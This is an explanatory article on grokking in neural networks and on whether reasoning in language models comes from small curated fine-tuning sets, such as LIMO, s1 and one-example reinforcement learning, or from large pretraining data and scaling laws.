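# Grokking, and whether reasoning is learned from large data or from compact generalising circuits

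## The question, and what memorising, generalising and grokking mean

Grokking is a delayed form of learning in neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems. A network reaches near-perfect accuracy on its training examples but keeps failing on examples it hasn't seen. After much more training on the same material, it starts to get the unseen examples right as well. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described and named this pattern in *Grokking*, based on experiments at OpenAI with small tables of arithmetic.

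The pattern is relevant to a dispute about how AI models learn to reason. Some researchers hold that a model can learn to reason from a handful of examples once it has the right internal structure. Others hold that only large and varied data can form that structure. Commercial language models make poor test cases because outsiders rarely know what was in their training text, so they cannot tell whether a problem is new to the model. When a network is trained on a table of sums, the experimenter knows exactly which examples it has seen.

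### A table with holes in it

To add two numbers from 0 to 6 modulo 7, we add them as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by 7. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) compares this kind of sum to reading a clock, on which five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Days of the week work the same way, with seven in place of twelve. The full table of sums modulo 7 has 49 cells, and the version below leaves out 14.

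| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 6 |
| **1** | ? | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? | 6 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? | 6 | 0 | ? |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 5 | 6 | 0 | ? | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 5 | ? | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? |
| **5** | ? | 6 | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **6** | 6 | ? | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The 35 visible cells are the training data, from which the network learns. The 14 hidden cells are the test data, which the experimenter uses only to check what it has learned. A lookup table that stores the visible answers gets all 35 training cells right but has no answer for a hidden cell such as 5 + 4. If it guesses among the seven possible answers, it will get about two of the 14 hidden cells right. A rule (add, then subtract 7 if the total is 7 or more) gives 2 for 5 + 4 and gets every hidden cell right. A model overfits when it does well on its training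 data but badly on the test data, as the lookup table does.

A good test score does not show which rule the network has found. If the lookup table also used the rule that the order of the two numbers makes no difference, it could fill 12 of the 14 holes and score 86% without having learned addition. It would miss only 0 + 5 and 5 + 0, because each is the other's mirror image and both are hidden. Power and colleagues found that symmetrical operations tended to need less data than similar operations in which order matters, though they suspected that their network's design was partly responsible.

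The networks in these experiments have a harder task than a person reading the table, because they receive arbitrary symbols, not digits. They have to learn how the symbols relate to one another from the visible cells alone. Power and colleagues liken this to solving a Sudoku.

### Weights, circuits and weight decay

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple connected units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections. To answer 5 + 4 modulo 7, it computes seven scores, called logits, one for each possible answer, and gives the answer with the highest score. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss. The loss is a number that is higher when the network has less confidence in the right answers to the training examples.

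Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design also used in large language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (symbols or pieces of words) and refines its representation of each one layer by layer. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention determines how much information each position receives from the others, so information from the "5" and the "4" can reach the position where the answer belongs.

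*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses "circuit" to mean an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits. A memorising circuit stores the training answers one by one, like the lookup table, and fails on new inputs, while a generalising circuit computes answers by a rule that also works on new inputs. A network can contain both, and its logits then blend the outputs of the two. Both circuits give the right answer in all 35 visible cells, so training accuracy is the same for both.

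Weight decay can. It is a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights during training, and Varma and colleagues write it as a second term in the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + α · ½‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for all the weights together, ‖θ‖ for their overall size and α for the strength of the penalty. Even when every training answer is right, the network can lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident. That means larger logits, which ordinarily require larger weights, but larger weights increase the penalty. A circuit that produces large logits from small weights keeps both the loss and the penalty low, and Varma and colleagues call it efficient. They argue that every additional visible cell makes the memorising circuit less efficient, because it has one more answer to store, while the rule already covers the new cell. At some number of training examples, the critical data size, the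 two circuits are equally efficient. Above it, training with weight decay favours the rule.

They note that when there are few possible inputs, even the complete set may be smaller than the critical size. Training on the 49-cell table above may therefore never favour the rule, and the table serves here only as an illustration. The experiments use larger moduli, such as 97, with 9,409 cells, or 113, with 12,769.

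### When late learning counts as grokking

A usable definition of grokking needs thresholds. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) defines the delay as running from the first pass through the data at which training accuracy reaches 99% to the first at which accuracy on held-out data reaches 98%. If the delay is zero, the network has generalised without grokking.

Networks often generalise as soon as they fit the training data, without the delay seen in grokking. The experiments in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) train the network on 20% of the modulo-97 table, or 1,882 cells, because models given larger shares generalise without that delay. The share that produces grokking depends on the set-up. For sums modulo 113, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports grokking with 30 to 50% of the table visible, and slower grokking at the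 lower shares. Pearce and colleagues found that the strength of weight decay also matters. In their small networks, too little left the model stuck with its memorised answers, a moderate amount produced grokking, more made training and test loss fall together, and too much prevented any learning. So a network that never groks may have failed to find the rule or may have found it without delay.

People also use the word for cases it does not fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reserves it for a large delay between fitting the training data and generalising, and warns against applying it to every late improvement in a curve. The delay can have more than one cause. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) separates three events that are often hard to tell apart on a learning curve: fitting the training data, learning a useful feature, and reaching high test accuracy.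 In its simplified model, the useful part of the solution can be nearly in place while leftovers from fitting the training data still reduce test accuracy. On the modulo-7 table, a network might already have arranged its seven symbols in a ring and still give wrong answers in the hidden cells.

### From small tables to language models

A network in a grokking experiment usually starts from random weights and trains on one table until the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the several stages of training a language model. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower set, which for reasoning usually means problems with worked solutions. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the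 model attempts mathematics or programming problems itself, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result.

Recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the hidden cell, a model might write "5 plus 4 is 9, and 9 minus 7 is 2."

The 14 hidden cells are an in-distribution test, because an experimenter would pick them at random from the same table as the visible ones. An out-of-distribution test departs from the training data in some defined way, such as asking for 5 + 4 + 6 after training only on sums of two numbers, or asking which day falls four days after a Friday. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built both kinds of test into a set of artificial word problems. They pretrained models on problems of two to ten arithmetic operations, then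 tested them on problems of up to twenty. In separate runs, they kept the arithmetic the same and changed the story around it, for instance from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school.

### What the studies count as reasoning

These studies measure reasoning by whether a model correctly answers new problems that need several steps. This measure is objective and easy to apply, but it doesn't check how the model reached its answer. For example, a model that solves 5 + 4 − 6 by writing "5 and 4 make 8, and 8 less 6 is 3" is marked correct because its final answer is right, even though both steps are wrong.

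Requiring a correct proof as well as a correct final answer lowers some models' scores much more than others'. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with backgrounds in olympiad mathematics marked more than 5,000 proofs written by language models. Under this stricter standard, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), where other language models marked each step, the fall on olympiad inequalities reached 65.5% for some models. Those models are now more than a year old, but the gap remains. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) report in *IMProofBench*, a regularly updated collection of research-level problems, that the later GPT-5.4 scored 75% on final answers and produced complete proofs for 49% of the tasks. The two figures cover different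 sets of questions, so the difference between them is only a rough guide. On the 45 questions with both kinds of mark, the correlation between final-answer scores and the human graders' marks was 0.51.

Marking every step is an imperfect solution, because requiring a flawless trace would penalise a model for mistakes in work it discarded. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined reasoning traces and found that only 14.4% of the wrong steps led to a wrong final answer. Another 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach, and the remaining 6.0% fed into a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty because they generate their own problems and so know which steps the solution requires. They count an answer as correct only if those steps are correct too.

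Contamination is a separate weakness. If the test questions were in the training data, they aren't new problems, and a model can answer them from memory. A single sum modulo 97 is also hardly a problem of several steps. Grokking experiments show how a network learns a rule, but extending that explanation to long chains of reasoning requires separate evidence.

### The two claims

One side claims that a few examples are enough to make a model reason once it has suitable internal structure. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) make this claim in *LIMO* for models whose pretraining has already covered the subject thoroughly, and they require examples that spell out each step. The other side claims that forming such structure takes a large amount of data.

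Both claims can be true. Suppose a language model was pretrained on so much text about calendars that it contains a circuit for counting round the week. If it is then fine-tuned on a few cells from the modulo-7 table, written in seven unfamiliar symbols, it only has to learn which symbol stands for which day. A fresh network has no such circuit and will most likely memorise the cells. The pretrained model can learn from so few examples because it had already formed the circuit from large data. Ye and colleagues also attribute the ability to pretraining, so their version of the first claim assumes much of the second.

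Experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this division of labour. They pretrained small models on ten billion tokens of artificial problems, varying how often a second kind of story appeared in its simplest form, and then applied reinforcement learning in which half of the problems used that story. When the story made up none of the pretraining data, or 0.1%, the skill did not transfer to it. At 1% the skill did transfer, even on problems of twenty operations. But 1% of that corpus is about a hundred million tokens, and the reinforcement learning used 200,000 samples. The result therefore shows that late training depends on what the model learned in early training, but leaves open whether a few examples would have been enough for the late training.

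### Where the views part

The conflict begins when someone adds "only" to the second claim. A researcher who thinks that good design, or a small and well-chosen training set, can produce a generalising circuit disagrees that only large data will do. To settle this, we need to know how such a circuit forms, and specifically why a network that already answers all 35 visible cells correctly goes on to find the rule.

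Grokking can be used to support either side of the question of how much data this takes. 1,882 examples are very few by the standards of language models, but they are a fifth of all possible sums modulo 97, and no corpus holds a fifth of all the problems that people might put to a language model.

The variety of training examples may matter more than their number. Thirty-five cells scattered over the modulo-7 table include every symbol in both positions. The first five rows also contain 35 cells, but a network trained on them never sees 5 or 6 as the first number. If variety matters more, then "large data" partly stands in for "varied data", and a smaller, better-chosen set might work just as well.

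It is also uncertain whether anything like grokking happens when language models learn from ordinary text, which does not divide as neatly into visible and hidden cells.

When training on a few examples improves a model, it may teach the model something new or elicit an ability it already had. One way to check is to let the model attempt each problem many times before and after the extra training. Zhang and colleagues allow 128 attempts. If correct solutions already turned up among the earlier attempts, the training probably made an existing ability more reliable. Correct solutions that appear only after the training are stronger evidence of new learning.

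## The case that a few examples suffice once the structure exists

The argument that a few examples are enough began with a simpler skill than reasoning. In LIMA (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. According to Ye and colleagues, this was enough for a model to learn particular response formats and handle tasks outside the training set. It was unclear whether so few examples would also be enough for mathematics, where a solution needs many interdependent steps. Developers usually taught mathematics by fine-tuning on tens or hundreds of thousands of worked problems.

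Ye and colleagues proposed that a model can learn to reason from a few examples if it has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and the examples spell out each step, so that it can use them as "cognitive templates". They called this the LIMO hypothesis, short for "less is more". They argue that these two conditions, rather than the difficulty of the task, determine how many examples a model needs.

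"LIMO: Less Is More for Reasoning" argues that recent models already have the knowledge they need, because developers put so much mathematics into pretraining. By its figures, Meta's Llama 2 trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. Newer models can also write thousands of tokens to work through a problem before they answer. The examples then only have to show the model how to use those tokens.

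Ye and colleagues test the hypothesis by training models and scoring their answers, so any evidence their results provide for generalising circuits inside the models is indirect.

### From tens of millions of problems to 800

The original LIMO training set, from February 2025, had 817 problems. In July 2025 Ye and colleagues released a revised paper with a new set of 800. The procedure below comes from the revised paper.

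The researchers started with tens of millions of mathematics problems, including past competition papers and Chinese school and university exercises. They discarded every problem that a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, solved within four attempts. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then made 32 attempts at each remaining problem, and they kept only the 2,125 problems it solved between one and three times. They also checked that none of these overlapped with the test questions.

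Three reasoning models wrote the solutions: DeepSeek's R1, the distilled model that had done the filtering, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Ye and colleagues scored each solution using simple counts. Length made up 30% of the score, words such as "check" and "verify" 20%, tentative words such as "perhaps" 25%, and connectives such as "therefore" 25%. They kept the highest-scoring solution to each problem, then selected the 800 problem-solution pairs with the highest scores.

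This score measures how a solution is written and doesn't check its steps, but it predicted how useful the solution was for training. Ye and colleagues took 500 problems with several correct solutions each and sorted the solutions into five levels by score. Models trained on higher levels did better on both tests. Since all the solutions were correct, the difference came from how they were written, although the higher levels probably also contained more text.

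LIMO fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights that had already been trained to follow instructions. The model went through the 800 examples 15 times. Each solution was shorter than 16,384 tokens, so the whole set came to at most about 13 million tokens. These examples are much longer than those in a grokking experiment. The modulo-97 table has 1,882 training cells, but each is one short equation.

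### What the examples changed

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. MATH500 is an easier set of 500 competition problems. The table shows the revised results for the same base model after different kinds of fine-tuning.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of ten tests |
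|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| 100,000 from NuminaMath | 6.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
| 114,000 from OpenThoughts | 50.2% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| 800 from LIMO | 63.3% | 95.6% | 78.1% |

With the original 817 examples, the AIME score was 57.1%, against the same three comparison scores.

The abstract of the LIMO paper makes the gain from its 800 training examples look larger than it was, because it compares LIMO with a model trained on NuminaMath instead of with the base model. The NuminaMath model scored 6.5% on AIME, while the base model scored 16.5%, so the 800 examples added 46.8 points. The abstract also reports a 45.8-point improvement across varied tests, again over the NuminaMath model. The average improvement over the base model was 28.2 points.

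NuminaMath is a weak comparison because training on it made the base model worse. OpenThoughts is a better one, since DeepSeek R1 wrote its solutions, but it also covers coding, science and puzzles. Neither comparison isolates the number of examples. To test that, Ye and colleagues trained on the best 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 of their own 2,125 problems. With 400 examples the model scored 57.5% on AIME 2024. Going from 800 to 1,200 added 0.9 points, which is less than a third of one problem. With 2,000 examples the score reached 69.6%. These results support the claim that a few hundred examples achieve most of the gain, but not a literal reading of "less is more", because more data still helped even though the added examples had lower quality scores.

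The model also improved in subjects that the training set did not cover. After training on mathematics alone, its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, rose from 48.0% to 70.7%.

Contamination may have inflated the AIME figures, since the 2024 problems were public before Alibaba released Qwen2.5. The original LIMO model scored 44.6% on the 2025 exam, which took place after that release. This was 12.5 points lower than its 2024 score, though the 2025 problems may simply have been harder. Its 2025 score is still far above the base model's score on the 2024 exam.

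### The same examples on a weaker base

The paper's most informative experiment keeps the examples fixed and changes the model. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an earlier Alibaba model with the same architecture and number of weights, on the LIMO set. It scored 9.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 63.3% for Qwen2.5. In the original version of the paper, the figures were 10.0% and 57.1%. On MATH500, the older model scored 30.4 points lower.

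The 800 solutions apparently don't contain everything a model needs to reason, since both models should then have learned a good deal from them. Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to pretraining, because Qwen2.5 had seen better data, particularly in mathematics and code. The experiment can't show which feature of the pretraining mattered, since Alibaba changed several things between the two models. It does show that the examples do little for a model without the right preparation, which is the "once the structure exists" part of the claim.

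Model size matters as well. After fine-tuning on the LIMO set, the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 scored 2.5% on AIME 2024 and the 72-billion version scored 68.3%. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports the same pattern with an even smaller training set. Fine-tuning on 29 solutions by DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights became better at predicting the text of held-out solutions, but their reasoning performance improved little or got worse.

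In the same study, the larger, 32-billion-weight model also improved substantially when training adjusted only a small add-on, with 0.03% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning. It's hard to see how so small an add-on could hold a new set of mathematical skills. It could more easily change when the model uses the skills it already has, but separate tests are needed to establish that.

### A thousand examples and the word "Wait"

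A second group reached a similar result at about the same time, using different problems and a different source of solutions. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a solution to each. After removing faulty entries, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could answer, which left 24,496. They then repeatedly picked a field at random, such as geometry or combinatorics, and drew a question from it, favouring questions with long solutions. The final 1,000 questions covered 50 fields.

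Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Muennighoff and colleagues then raised the score to 56.7% with a method they call budget forcing. When the model is about to stop and give its answer, the software blocks the stop and adds the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecks its work. In one of their examples, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", then goes through the letters again after "Wait" is added and finds three.

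Those two steps amount to seven more problems solved out of 30, and then another two. The tests are small enough for the measuring procedure to matter. Ye and colleagues report a score of 16.5% for the base model, while Muennighoff and colleagues report 26.7% for the same model on the same exam. A difference of a few points between the fine-tuned models therefore means little, but the rise from either baseline is too large to be explained by differences in measurement.

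An automatic grader judged 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 training set correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest on purpose because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. So many errors should have done serious damage if the examples were teaching mathematics. The result makes more sense if the model already knew the mathematics and picked up a habit of working at length from the examples. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which returns to the s1 experiment, draws this conclusion outright, describing reasoning as "latent in pretrained weights".

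However, a thousand examples did not match the best results from larger sets. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen2.5 base model on 800,000 reasoning samples, the model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could reach that level.

### The cost of the teacher

Strong reasoning models wrote the solutions in both training sets, and those models had themselves needed a great deal of data. The LIMO procedure used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model trained on 800,000 samples, to select problems and write solutions. Those samples came from DeepSeek R1, which, according to Muennighoff and colleagues, had gone through reinforcement learning on millions of samples. Counting only the last 800 examples leaves out the data needed to produce them.

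The quality of the teacher also affects the student. Muennighoff and colleagues later made a second version, s1.1, which they describe as better. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), this version replaced the Gemini solutions with ones by DeepSeek R1. The share of correct solutions rose from 53.6% to 63.0%. The original s1 model also did not outscore its teacher, Gemini, which scored 60.0% on AIME 2024.

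This objection limits what the experiments can prove about the total resources needed to build a reasoning model. A developer without access to R1 or Gemini could not have followed either recipe. The objection does less damage to the narrower claim about what a well-prepared model needs in order to learn. Qwen1.5 received the same solutions from the same teachers and stayed at 9.2%, so the teachers' work could not make up for weak preparation. But these experiments don't show whether the well-prepared model would have improved without a teacher. Testing that requires removing the worked solutions.

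### Reinforcement learning on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single problem. The training example contained only the question and its final answer, so the model had to produce the reasoning itself. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had pretrained for mathematics.

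In the question, the pressure P of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area A and the cube of the wind speed V, so P = kAV³. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, so k = 1/256. The model has to find the wind speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. At that speed, V³ = 2048, so V is about 12.7. The dataset lists the answer as 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

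At each training step the model makes 1,024 attempts at this question, in groups of eight. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the listed one and 0 if it doesn't. The method then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning in the right attempts more likely and that in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

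Training the model in this way on a single problem raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score. Across six mathematics tests, the best single problem raised the average from 17.6% to 35.7%, and the full set raised it to 35.9%.

Wang and colleagues had ranked the problems by how much the model's success on each one varied during an earlier run on the full set, so choosing a problem this way required all the data. But the choice didn't matter much. They trained on 14 problems separately, taken from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, and 12 of them raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. The other two were a problem whose listed answer was wrong and one that was too hard for the model, so the model almost never earned a reward on either.

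Training on a single geometry problem also improved scores in algebra and number theory, and raised accuracy on a set of easier school science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%. Training on the full set of 1,209 problems instead lowered accuracy on those science questions to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked better than any natural one.

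One sail problem cannot contain the methods needed for hundreds of competition questions. The model could also solve most of the problem before it was trained on it, when 57.8% of its sampled answers were 12.7 or 12.70. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the reasoning ability and that training on the problem activated it.

Some of the gain, though, had little to do with reasoning. On one test question, the untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave a final answer. A model that does this scores low even on problems it could solve, and its score jumps once it learns to finish properly. Wang and colleagues found that fixing the format explains much of the improvement from training on some single problems, and a similarly large part of that from training on the full set.

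They also trained the model without any reward, using only a term that encourages more varied output. After 20 steps it scored 63.4% on MATH500. Most of the rise from 36.0% to 73.6% therefore didn't require telling the model whether its answers were right. The remaining ten points or so seem to depend on the reward.

The effect was also much smaller in a model from another family. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 17.5% on the six-test average to 19.0% with one problem, 21.0% with two, and 19.8% with the full set of 1,209. One or two problems again did about as well as the full set. The small gains fit the view that a few examples are enough only where pretraining has left something to activate. The large headline numbers therefore describe one family of models.

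### Late gains that are not grokking

Wang and colleagues saw a pattern that looks like grokking. Accuracy on the single training problem came close to 100% before step 100, but test scores kept rising for well over a thousand steps. When the model trained on the sail problem, its average across six tests rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. When it trained on a geometry problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, more than half of the total gain.

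The model eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps, and well over a million attempts at the sail problem, its reasoning on that problem mixed correct working with nonsense in several languages. Its answers to test questions remained readable, and it still scored 74% on MATH500.

Wang and colleagues tested whether this was grokking by switching the parts of the training loss on and off. The reward term applies the advantages described above, the variety term encourages more varied output, and the closeness term keeps the model near the original. The remaining part, weight decay, is the same penalty as in the grokking experiments.

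| Parts of the loss in use | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Reward term | 71.8% |
| Reward term, weight decay | 71.4% |
| Reward term, variety term | 75.6% |
| All four parts | 74.8% |
| Weight decay, closeness term | 39.0% |

Weight decay made almost no difference. Since grokking depends strongly on weight decay and similar penalties, Wang and colleagues conclude that the two phenomena are distinct. The test isn't decisive on its own, because it covers only one training problem and one model, and it relies on sensitivity to weight decay to identify grokking.

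A stronger reason to keep them apart is that the model here could already solve the sail problem and many of the test questions before training began, whereas a network that groks fails on new examples at first. The model's late improvement therefore needn't involve a change from memorising to generalising.

The training method suggests a simpler explanation. When all eight attempts in a group are right, every advantage is zero and the reward term has no effect. Once the model has nearly mastered its problem, it can learn from the reward only when an attempt fails. More varied output makes failures more common and exposes the model to new ways of reaching the right answer. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' results. Without the variety term, test scores improved little after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and making the attempts more random added another 0.8.

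### How much the choice of examples matters

The LIMO hypothesis requires high-quality examples, and both LIMO and s1 put great effort into selecting them. Huang and Guo (2025), in *Input-Time Scaling*, tested whether that effort was necessary. They drew 1,000 mathematics examples at random from a later and much larger OpenThoughts collection and kept only those whose solutions contained a marked final answer. Nobody had checked the answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set and, separately, on the LIMO set.

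The random examples did better, with an average of 68.8% over four tests against 61.6% for LIMO. The two models were less than one problem apart on AIME 2024 and three problems apart on AIME 2025. The clearest difference was on the 198 science questions of GPQA, where the scores were 66.7% for the random set and 53.5% for LIMO.

Huang and Guo also put a short description of a person, or persona, in front of each question. Some personas were relevant to the question and others were not. Scores on the random set rose when personas were present in both training and testing, even when the personas were irrelevant. The best of the 16 combinations scored 76.7% on AIME 2024 and 70.0% on AIME 2025, though with only 30 problems per exam, the top result will be partly due to luck. Models trained with personas but tested without them scored between 33% and 43% on AIME 2024, so some of the benefit may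 come from making the test questions look like the training questions.

They also found that training on 15,000 examples from the same collection gave results about 15% worse than training on 1,000. They attribute this to repetition, since the collection contains 16 solutions to each question. The training schedule could also be a cause. Their standard run has 240 updates of 48 examples, enough to go through 1,000 examples more than 11 times. If the larger run was the same length, it ended before the model had seen all 15,000 examples.

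These results weaken the case for careful selection but not the case for small training sets, since the random set had only 1,000 examples. They also strengthen the objection about teachers, because even the solutions in this lightly curated set were long pieces of reasoning written by a strong model, QwQ-32B.

Muennighoff and colleagues got the opposite result on selection. When they picked 1,000 examples at random from their own pool, or chose only for length or only for variety, AIME 2024 scores were about 30% worse on average than with their full method. Training on all 59,000 gave no substantial gain over the selected 1,000. Muennighoff and colleagues drew their random set from a pool of Gemini solutions, while Huang and Guo drew theirs from a different pool, with solutions from QwQ-32B. Selection may matter more when the solutions are weaker. Applying the same selection methods to both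 teachers' solutions to the same questions would show whether the difference in teachers explains the disagreement.

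## The case that large, varied data must form the structure first

The LIMO examples improved Qwen2.5 far more than the older Qwen1.5. Researchers who put data first see that gap as the main thing to explain. They think the newer model could use the examples because pretraining had already formed the circuits it needed, and that only a large and varied body of text could have formed them.

### From the bitter lesson to scaling laws

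This view draws on *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that AI systems built on human knowledge repeatedly lose to simpler methods that use more computation. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, while general methods keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

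The essay is mainly about computation, not data. It recommends search and learning, and one of its examples of learning is a Go program that generates its own training games by playing against itself. It is relevant here because it also claims that the contents of minds are too complex for people to design by hand. If nobody can write down the circuits that reasoning requires, a general learning method has to find them, and it needs data that contains them.

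Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's loss falls as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of training text and the computation used, so each tenfold increase in one of these resources lowers the loss by the same proportion. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, and the network's width and depth made little difference within a wide range. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to train very large models on a relatively modest amount of text.

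Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion. After training more than 400 models, they advised developers to increase weights and text in equal proportion. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, the earlier advice was wrong because Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from the early part of training, which favoured large models trained briefly. Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the loss:

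L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and they estimated the constants again:

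L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their advice, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Doubling the text would cut the last term to 0.058 and the loss to about 1.96. Halving that term would take nearly seven times as much text.

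Differences in loss this small can accompany large differences in ability. Gopher, an earlier model, had four times as many weights as Chinchilla and was trained on a quarter of the text, using the same amount of computation. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.99. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. This comparison is better evidence about knowledge than about reasoning, because Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in only four subjects, and two of them were college mathematics and formal logic.

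The constants are still uncertain. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits 217 of the smaller training runs and gets a data exponent of 0.46 instead of 0.37. The best-known result, about 20 tokens per weight, is only the ratio that gives the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers deliberately train many small models on far more text than that, because a small model is cheaper to run.

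### How a smooth curve can hide sudden learning

In the scaling laws, the average loss over all kinds of text falls smoothly, whereas grokking is abrupt. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of how both can be true.

They propose that a model's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm, and at any moment the model either has it or doesn't. Some quanta help with predictions much more often than others, and training picks up the most useful ones first. Michaud and colleagues also assume that usefulness follows a power law. If we rank the quanta from most to least used, the share of predictions that need quantum k is

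p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly use falls off. It's a different quantity from the α in the formula for Chinchilla.

Suppose that a prediction has loss b if the model lacks the quantum it needs, and a lower loss a if the model has it. A model with the first n quanta still pays the extra b − a on every prediction that needs a later one. The share of those predictions is the sum of p_k over all k above n, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. The average loss is therefore

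L ≈ a + constant/n^α

This falls smoothly as n grows, even though each quantum arrives all at once.

To bring in data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs some minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a quantum, and they cite grokking as a precedent for such a threshold. In a training set of D examples, about D·p_k need quantum k. The model learns every quantum for which this number reaches τ, so n grows in proportion to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and

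L − a ∝ 1/D^(α/(α+1))

If α is 0.4, the hundredth quantum is about 630 times rarer than the first, so a model needs about 630 times as much data to learn it. With ten times as much data, a model learns about five times as many quanta and its excess loss roughly halves.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. The input contains 100 bits, each a 0 or a 1, and a signal that specifies the subtask. Each subtask has its own three bits, and the network must output whether their sum is odd or even. The most common subtask makes up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. As the training set grew from 10,000 examples to 5 million, the average loss fell along a smooth power law, but the network failed at each subtask until the training set reached a certain size. It learned the subtasks roughly in order from most to least common.

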